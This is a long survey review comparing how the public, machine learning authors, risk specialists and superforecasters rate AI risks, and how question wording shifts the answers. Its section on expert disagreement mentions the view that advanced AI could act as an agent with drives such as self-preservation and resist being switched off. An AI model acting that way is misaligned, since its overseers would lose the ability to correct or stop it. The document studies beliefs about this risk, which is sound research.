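One comparison found experts more negative than the public on most subjects. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked a nationally representative sample of US adults how AI would affect 15 areas of life by 2040, and asked technology experts around the world similar questions in what it calls a non-scientific canvassing. The table shows the share of each group that expected more negative than positive effects in the seven areas on both groups' lists of main concerns.

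| Area | US adults | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66% | 79% |
| Employment opportunities | 55% | 43% |
| Politics and elections | 51% | 67% |
| Relationships with others | 46% | 46% |
| Basic human rights | 41% | 54% |
| Civility in society | 40% | 52% |
| Wealth inequality | 37% | 70% |

The experts were more negative than the public in five of the seven areas, and the public was more negative in only one, employment. On average, 59% of experts and 48% of the public expected mainly negative effects. This reverses the usual gap, but a sample of experts gathered in this way can't show what experts in general believe. People who worry about how technology affects society may be more likely to answer a survey from a centre that studies the subject.

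The two groups also ranked the seven areas differently. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 for no overall relationship, is exactly 0. Most of the disagreement comes from employment, which the public ranked second and the experts last, and wealth inequality, which the public ranked last and the experts second. Without those two, the correlation is 0.7. Leaving out areas that neither group worried about also lowers the correlation.

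A smaller survey, mostly of Europeans, found the familiar gap. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public, using answers from 2025. They asked how respondents saw AI's impact on society at present and in the long term, for example over the next ten years. The public was more negative on both questions:

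| Expected impact on society | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Negative at present | 83% | 46% |
| Negative in the long term | 77% | 51% |
| Positive in the long term | 10% | 33% |

Loakman and Lin's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen practitioner would give a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen member of the public 71% of the time about the present and 66% about the long term, counting a tie as half. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50%. The groups therefore overlap a good deal, which the survey percentages alone can obscure.

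Both groups were gloomier than Pew's. Only a third of the practitioners expected a positive long-term impact, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. Differences in country, year, time horizon and recruitment could all contribute. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website for finding survey participants, and asked them to pass the survey on. The survey was available only in English. People who feel strongly about AI are more likely to answer such an invitation, and friends who pass a survey to each other tend to share opinions.

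The public sample was also unusual because 30% of respondents worked in technology outside AI, although their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest. Loakman and Lin argue that Pew's use of a standing panel creates a substantial response bias, but their own opt-in method is more exposed to that problem. Their survey is useful mainly as a sign that the gap also exists outside the United States.

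It also offers some support for a shared ranking. The two groups named broadly similar areas in which AI did more harm than good, and the reliability of information was viewed most negatively overall. But practitioners were much more likely to see benefits. Among the public, 56% thought AI had no overall benefit in any of the areas listed, compared with 21% of practitioners.

Researchers had also compared the two groups before ChatGPT. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the 2018 survey that asked US adults about 15 global risks. In 2019 Zhang and other colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, reporting the results in 2021. In one of the clearest contrasts, the public placed the US military among the institutions it trusted most to develop AI, while the researchers had little trust in militaries. The two surveys show that the groups already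 differed over who should control AI, but they do not establish that the public rated each harm higher.

### Which results recur

In most of the surveys, the public views AI more negatively than experts do, but the evidence on ranking is more mixed. Only the 2023 survey provides evidence of a gap on the most extreme risks.

| Result | Found by | Contrary or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Level: the public is more negative overall | Gruetzemacher and colleagues; Pew Research Center; Forecasting Research Institute; Loakman and Lin | Experts were more negative in five of seven areas in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's comparison |
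| Ranking: both groups put the risks in a similar order | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for broad classes; Pew Research Center, for the top three of six concerns; Loakman and Lin | No overall relationship across the Imagining the Digital Future Center's seven areas |
| Agreement: false or unreliable information is a leading concern | Pew Research Center; Loakman and Lin | None in these surveys |
| Agreement: AI is unlikely to help elections | Pew Research Center; Imagining the Digital Future Center | Experts were more negative than the public in the second survey |
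| Disagreement: the public is more worried about jobs | Pew Research Center; Imagining the Digital Future Center | Experts expected more losses among truck drivers |
| Disagreement: experts think AI more capable or expect faster progress | Pew Research Center; Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts for the end of 2026 were close |
| One survey only: voters rate existential risks as more likely than experts do | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | The other surveys did not compare the groups on this |
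| One survey only: the gap is wider than usual for misuse such as terrorism | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | The other surveys did not compare the groups on this |
| One survey only: experts are far more worried about wealth inequality | Imagining the Digital Future Center | Non-scientific sample of experts |

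## How the result depends on which experts are asked

Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared voters with researchers who had published machine learning papers. Judging whether terrorists will misuse AI or whether an arms race will end in war takes more than knowing how to train an AI system. People who study the harm AI might do and people with a record of accurate forecasts therefore also have a claim to be experts. Their answers differ considerably from those of the machine learning researchers, and some of them are more worried than the public.

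In many fields, people can identify experts by their results. For example, anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against a year of weather. But nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened, so survey teams choose experts by their publications, job experience or accuracy on other questions.

### Machine learning authors

The largest survey of AI authors took place in the same month as the survey of voters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal in 2022. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of working addresses, ten times the response rate of Gruetzemacher and colleagues. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views on risk.

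Machine learning authors gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was also 5% for the next 100 years, and 10% when the question was about humans failing to control AI. The averages were much higher, between 14% and 19%, because some respondents gave very high figures. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more. Machine learning authors may be less worried than voters, but many of them are still worried.

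They were also concerned about less extreme harms. Of the 1,345 authors who rated 11 scenarios for the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

These answers are now three years old. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to the question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that asked 241 AI models the same question, still compared their answers with the 2023 human answers.

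### Risk specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people who work on AI risk using the Delphi method, which repeats a survey over several rounds so that people can revise their answers. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw how the whole panel had answered, along with other experts' reasons but not their names, and could change their ratings. They did this again in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

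Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others by reputation alone. Sharing reasons helps clear up disagreements caused by different readings of a definition. However, the method cannot correct a mistake the whole panel shares.

To qualify for the panel, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Machine learning papers that did not address risk would not have met the second condition. The panel came from 37 countries and, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, included government policymakers, staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. Only nine panelists said they worked for a leading AI company. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

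The severity scale had five levels and covered ten kinds of harm. The table shows two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
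| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each was by 2030. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives the expected severity. An expert who chose 5%, 10%, 35%, 30% and 20%, from negligible to catastrophic, would have an expected severity of 0.05 + 0.2 + 1.05 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 3.5. That is close to the panel's average for the risks at the top of its list:

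| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, hacking or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics: a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
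| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Expected severity differs by only 0.05 across the five, so their order means little. The estimated chances of catastrophe are also imprecise. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%.

"Business as usual" meant that companies and governments took no extra precautions specific to AI. In that scenario, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In the other scenario, companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The result for environmental harm is weaker than the others because only 34 panellists claimed expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario only briefly,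 so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

False information came fifth, and bias and loss of privacy fell outside the top five. Bias and privacy also missed the top five when all 272 experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation, deliberate disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities.

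The voters' 2023 list, ranked by likelihood times impact, was partly similar but also included loss of privacy. The severity scale may explain some of the difference over privacy. A leak affecting a million people counted only as "substantial", and harm to privacy counted as "catastrophic" only if it meant a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy.

The experts thought that AI users and other members of the public were the most vulnerable to these risks, and that general-purpose AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing them.

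### What counts as a catastrophe

The specialists' 21.5% and the machine learning authors' 5% are estimates for different outcomes, so they don't show that specialists are four times as worried. The 5% refers to extinction or something close to it. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be a financial loss of just over $100 billion, roughly the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005, or more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide. It could also be a harm with no death toll or price, such as the global collapse of democracy. Someone could, without contradiction, give a 21.5% chance to a catastrophe in this sense and almost none to extinction.

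The specialists' 21.5% is an average, while the authors' 5% is a median. The authors' average on the same question was 16.2%. Having 18 risks above 10% also doesn't make disaster nearly certain, because the same event could count under several headings and the risks are probably correlated.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Specialists and superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another, which should have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together.

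The AI specialists and the superforecasters remained far apart. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period was 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, compared with 0.7% and 2.1% for the superforecasters. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger, the tournament report's lead author, warned that nobody knows how to obtain reliable forecasts of such unlikely events, so both groups' estimates could be too high or too low.

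Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own figures are far higher, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times their threshold for deaths. The comparison therefore can't show how much more worried their panel was.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that had answers within a few years. They may be better than specialists at avoiding overconfidence, but that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event eighty years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats this as an open question, which the tournament's forecasts for 2030 may help answer. Until then, the superforecasters' low estimates are a good reason to doubt the specialists' figures but not to dismiss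 them.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such gaps. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Their answers tended to follow one of two views. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent, with drives of its own such as self-preservation. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

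| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups leaned towards agreeing with the last statement. They disagreed more about how large the risks are and whether an off switch would contain them.

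Many participants did not know the arguments for the second view. Sixty-three percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better communication should therefore start with the basic concepts. But low concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who find a worry far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

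The safety researchers' averages need particular caution because the group seems to have been very small, and most of its members came from the same fellowship programme as Field. The percentages Field gives for people's jobs fit a total of 86 respondents, only eight of them safety researchers. Every average for that group is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that seven people rated the statements.

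Experts also disagree about how fast AI will progress, and this could account for much of the gap in the tournament. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe of the size used in the tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Those figures are close to the 2.1% that superforecasters gave in 2022 and the 12% that AI specialists gave. The comparison is only suggestive, because the people and the year were different. But two experts who agree about how dangerous a given system would be could still give risk estimates that differ several-fold if they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

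### Worried specialists and interested developers

Either kind of expert might be biased about the risks. People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, while people who build AI have money, status and years of work tied up in it.

The first worry has some support. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that having them rate only their own areas may raise the figures further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI authors. The wording was slightly different and AI had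 advanced in the meantime, but the study gives self-selection as a likely cause.

Still, people may also become worried because of what they learn. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Another of their tables seems to show a far larger difference, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. The 71% can't be right if the median for both groups was 5%, as they also report, because at least half of the first group must then have answered 5% or less. The smaller difference is safer to rely on, and it fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to question people before they choose a field and again some years later.

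There is less evidence that commercial interest lowers estimates. Authors in industry and in universities both gave a median chance of extinction of 5%, and industry authors were only slightly more hopeful about good outcomes. In Field's survey, industry staff and academics differed by 0.3 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7. Comparing industry with academia is a weak test, however, because academics also gain grants, students and prestige from progress in AI. The comparison rules out a large effect of working for a company, but not a bias shared by everyone who builds AI.

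Neither worry justifies throwing out a group's answers. It would be reasonable to treat the specialists' probabilities as somewhat high, and to keep in mind that most of the authors have not studied the harms in question.

### Where the public stands

Few surveys have put the same question to the public and to experts other than conference authors. LEAP's ninth wave did so in May and June 2026, asking for the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by the end of 2050. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The public was much less worried than the experts about this kind of event, the reverse of the 2023 result.

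The choice of experts probably contributed to this. Of the 277 experts who responded to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 were policy researchers at think tanks, 60 were economists, 57 worked in industry and only 63 were computer scientists. LEAP's public sample also seems more optimistic about AI than Americans in general, and it expects slower progress than experts do. The question matters as well. Voters in 2023 put the chance of a serious cyber attack within a decade or two above 50%, but their question did not specify an attack that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion.

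The superforecasters gave lower chances than specialists did of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but a slightly higher chance, 70%, of one that kills 50 people.

| Experts and selection rule | Question | Period | Experts' answer | Public compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conference authors (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Likelihood and impact of 18 harms | Next decade or two | Lower than voters' on both | Above |
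| US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences (Pew Research Center) | Concern about specific harms | None given | 25% very concerned about jobs, 55% about bias, 70% about inaccurate information | Above on jobs, level on bias, about level on inaccurate information |
| Authors at six leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) | Not compared |
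| Mixed panel of scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers (LEAP) | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By end of 2050 | 62% (median) | Below, at 35% |
| Superforecasters, chosen for past accuracy (LEAP) | Same | By end of 2050 | 70% (median) | Below, at 35% |
| Risk specialists with relevant work or research (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% (average) | Not compared, probably below |
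| AI specialists in the tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% (median) | Not compared |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Same | By 2100 | 2.1% (median) | Not compared |
| AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship (Field) | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated | None given | 1.57 out of 5 | Not compared |

The "probably below" for risk specialists is an inference from LEAP, whose experts gave a one in four chance of a major AI event by 2031. If that figure assumes that such an event happens by 2050, as their forecast for 2035 does, the overall chance by 2031 is about a quarter of the 62% chance by 2050, or 16%. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from a single risk by 2030. Its threshold for deaths was much higher than LEAP's, although it also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy. If the public is less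 worried than LEAP's experts about large but survivable disasters, it is probably less worried than the risk specialists too. The inference does not cover extinction, because the public's estimates of that risk can change enormously with the wording of the question.

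## How the wording and framing of questions change the answers

People's answers to questions about AI depend partly on the response scale, the options offered and what they have just read. The effect is greatest for existential risks, because few people have a settled view of how likely those risks are.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chances of various disasters by 2100 as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample for odds instead. Respondents first saw ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "1-in-X".

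| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Percentage answer is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the odds mean that human extinction is 50 times less likely than a person being killed by lightning. The same group had put the chance of extinction at 1 in 20, so neither figure can reflect a firm belief.

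The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages and also gave examples, so it can't show which change mattered more. The format may have lowered the answers because people usually see percentages in questions such as who will win an election, where the answer lies between 5% and 95%, while they see odds of one in millions in lotteries. But the examples included very rare events, which may have lowered the answers whatever the format. Giving the same examples as percentages to one group and as odds to another would separate the two effects.

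If the likelihood slider in the 2023 survey moved in whole percentage points, the lowest answer above zero was 1%, which is 150,000 times higher than 1 in 15 million. Anyone who thought extinction was possible but extremely unlikely would then have had to rate it impossible or greatly overstate its likelihood. This hardly affects harms that people consider about as likely as not, because 50% is as easy to express as 1 in 2. Existential risks would therefore probably stay at the bottom of a ranking by likelihood in either format, but the gap between them and other risks would be much larger if people answered in odds.

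A few high answers can also pull the average far above the median. If nine people put extinction at 1 in 15 million and a tenth person puts it at 50%, the median is 1 in 15 million but the average is 5%. Real answers are also lopsided. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US respondents about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%.

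Asking for odds instead of percentages can even reverse a comparison between groups. When asked for percentages, the graduates put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, higher than the 0.38% given by the tournament's superforecasters. When asked for odds, the graduates gave an estimate over 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters and specialists are more used to small probabilities, so a new format would probably change their answers less, but nobody knows how much less. Those two groups answered in the same format, so wording is less likely to explain their lasting disagreement, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

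The experts and voters surveyed in 2023 also answered on the same kind of slider, but it may not have distorted both groups' answers equally. Researchers who work with small probabilities may be more willing to leave the slider close to zero, which could explain part of the unusually wide gap on the likelihood of existential risks.

### Concern, risk and likelihood

Three polls from 2026 asked Americans about the end of humanity in different terms:

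| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

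The exact Quinnipiac wording comes from Roser. The Politico figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the figures from The Argument, a magazine, come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

These results are consistent with each other, because a person can be concerned about something unlikely, as most people who insure their house against fire are. Quinnipiac also made it easy to express concern by asking about a threat that "could potentially" arise at some unstated time. Nearly half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned.

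In the Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 27% in The Argument's poll falls between the 17% who were almost certain and the 37% who chose at least a significant risk, so the two polls may have found much the same opinion. The comparison is imperfect because The Argument surveyed registered voters, and did so before September, when a researcher left Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

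"Moderate" has no fixed numerical meaning. The typical machine learning author in Grace and colleagues' survey, who gave extinction or similar disempowerment a 5% chance, could reasonably have called that a moderate risk, which would put them in the 63%. The Politico result therefore can't show whether the public is more worried than experts.

Some headlines then changed the meaning again. The Express Tribune wrote that a majority "see risk", which matches the question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the same answers as fear, and Landymore's headline described them as terror. Politico had asked about the size of a risk, and two fifths of that majority had chosen the mildest of the three answers.

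### Middle options

Roser's comparison of five US surveys shows how much depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. All five used random samples, so volunteers for opt-in panels could not distort the comparison. Two of them had these results:

| Survey | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026: more concerned than excited, equally both, or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
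| Quinnipiac University, March 2026: more harm or more good | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

The negative share is almost the same in Pew's and Quinnipiac's surveys, but the positive share is nearly four times as high in Quinnipiac's. Negative answers therefore outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey and by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Many people who would choose a middle answer apparently lean towards a favourable view when they have to pick a side. Gallup's survey, which had a middle option like Pew's, also found 9% positive. The Pew and Quinnipiac questions also measure different things, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it.

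An Ipsos survey in October 2026 that allowed for stronger opinions found that 17% of adults thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% thought it "extremely good". According to *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, earlier surveys of the US public also consistently found more concern than excitement, but many people said they were "equally" concerned and excited when that was an option.

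Changes in wording can also affect trends. Pew found about two concerned people for every excited one in 2021, compared with almost six in 2026. But in 2021 it began with a short definition of AI and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may bring to mind something duller than "artificial intelligence". Pew treats the two results as one trend. The change is probably too large for the wording alone to explain, but part of it could come from the new question.

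Middle options matter for policy questions too. When the Politico poll offered two views, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, and 31% agreed that development should continue because of the benefits. The first view combines a judgement about today's AI with a policy, so neither option suited someone who wanted a pause but found today's AI disappointing. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

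### Rating and ranking

When people rate risks one at a time, they can give all of them a high score. If they have to choose between risks, they reveal their priorities, but not how worried they are overall.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 forced-choice questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so each message came up about three times per person. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least. People who would rate every message highly can't distort such a test, because they can pick only one of the four as the most compelling.

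Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour this result, since they take existential risk seriously and wanted to find out how to mobilise the public.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the 2023 survey, in which voters placed extinction among the most harmful risks. A person may think extinction is the worst possible outcome and still find a message about it unconvincing or too remote to act on. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message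 about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling.

The contrast with ratings is even sharper when voters have to weigh AI against other national issues. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (a quarter of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

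The share was lower still in a series of polls by the news outlet Puck. In Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters had to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, and then the second biggest. In its *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% chose AI first and another 2% chose it second. Random picks would have given each issue about 12% over the two choices. Crime reached 8% and the environment 6%.

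Jain's headline goes too far in saying that voters who expect extinction but leave AI out of their top two issues "don't care". An issue in third place can still matter a great deal to someone. People may also count AI under another heading, since a voter who fears losing a job to AI could reasonably choose the economy. Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar pattern from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs.

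A legislature needs both ratings and rankings. High ratings suggest that voters would accept a law to reduce a risk, while a low rank suggests that few would change their vote over that risk. The 2023 survey used only ratings, so it is better evidence of whether voters would accept a law than of whether they would change their vote.

### What people have just read

Experiments can show whether news coverage changes opinions, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. For their three experiments on distraction, Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

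| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

One group saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

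Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment measured whether participants thought AI would or could cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

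Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was modestly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the same question, the effect was no longer significant after a correction for the large number of tests. That correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no effects existed.

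One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed significance after the correction (adjusted *P* = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. Neither experiment showed a significant change in how likely people thought immediate harms were. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a few headlines do not cause much distraction, though months of coverage might have a different effect.

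In the third experiment, as in the 2023 survey, people thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones. However, they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, while the voters of 2023 had placed extinction and the collapse of civilisation among the most harmful risks. The difference in wording may explain this. Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact would be, and widespread job losses are significant. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a scale that ended in "catastrophic", which suits extinction better than job losses.

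Longer texts can change opinions more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 US participants before and after they read several pages about AI. The 97 who read articles warning of severe, large-scale dangers afterwards viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their opinions on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

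The result on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing, because participants answered the same question twice. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, in a fixed order, so the second set may simply have drawn more sceptical answers.

The other participants read neutral texts about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these texts described AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and half avoided such language. The wording had little or no effect on almost every measure. In a single sitting, the substance of a text seems to matter far more than its vocabulary, although critics have long suspected that describing AI in human terms inflates people's fears and hopes.

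### Competition with China

Two surveys asked Americans about their country's lead in AI without mentioning possible trade-offs, and many respondents valued that lead. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports more support.

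When the polling company Change Research asked voters about a specific downside of stricter AI rules, most still preferred the stricter rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if this meant potentially losing the lead to China. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules even if US companies became less competitive, yet most people in that survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

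A politician could therefore quote accurate polls for either side. The trade-off question is the better guide to a law that would slow US companies down, but its wording also matters, because "potentially" losing a lead sounds milder than losing it. Change Research found that a majority still supported stricter rules when the question mentioned China, but it did not ask a comparable group the same question without China in it, so its surveys can't show how many people that mention won over or put off.

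The Centre for the Governance of AI had tested such arguments in an experiment within its 2018 survey. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes, in the heading of its results, that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". The later polls fit that conclusion, since people gave a clear priority when pollsters asked them to choose between the two goals.

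### Experts and the wording of forecasts

Wording and framing affect experts' answers too. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% when the question specified that the outcome resulted from people failing to control AI. Losing control is only one way to reach that outcome, so reaching it that way can't be more likely than reaching it at all. Experts were also asked separately when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation. They gave much later dates for occupations, although an occupation is just a set of tasks.

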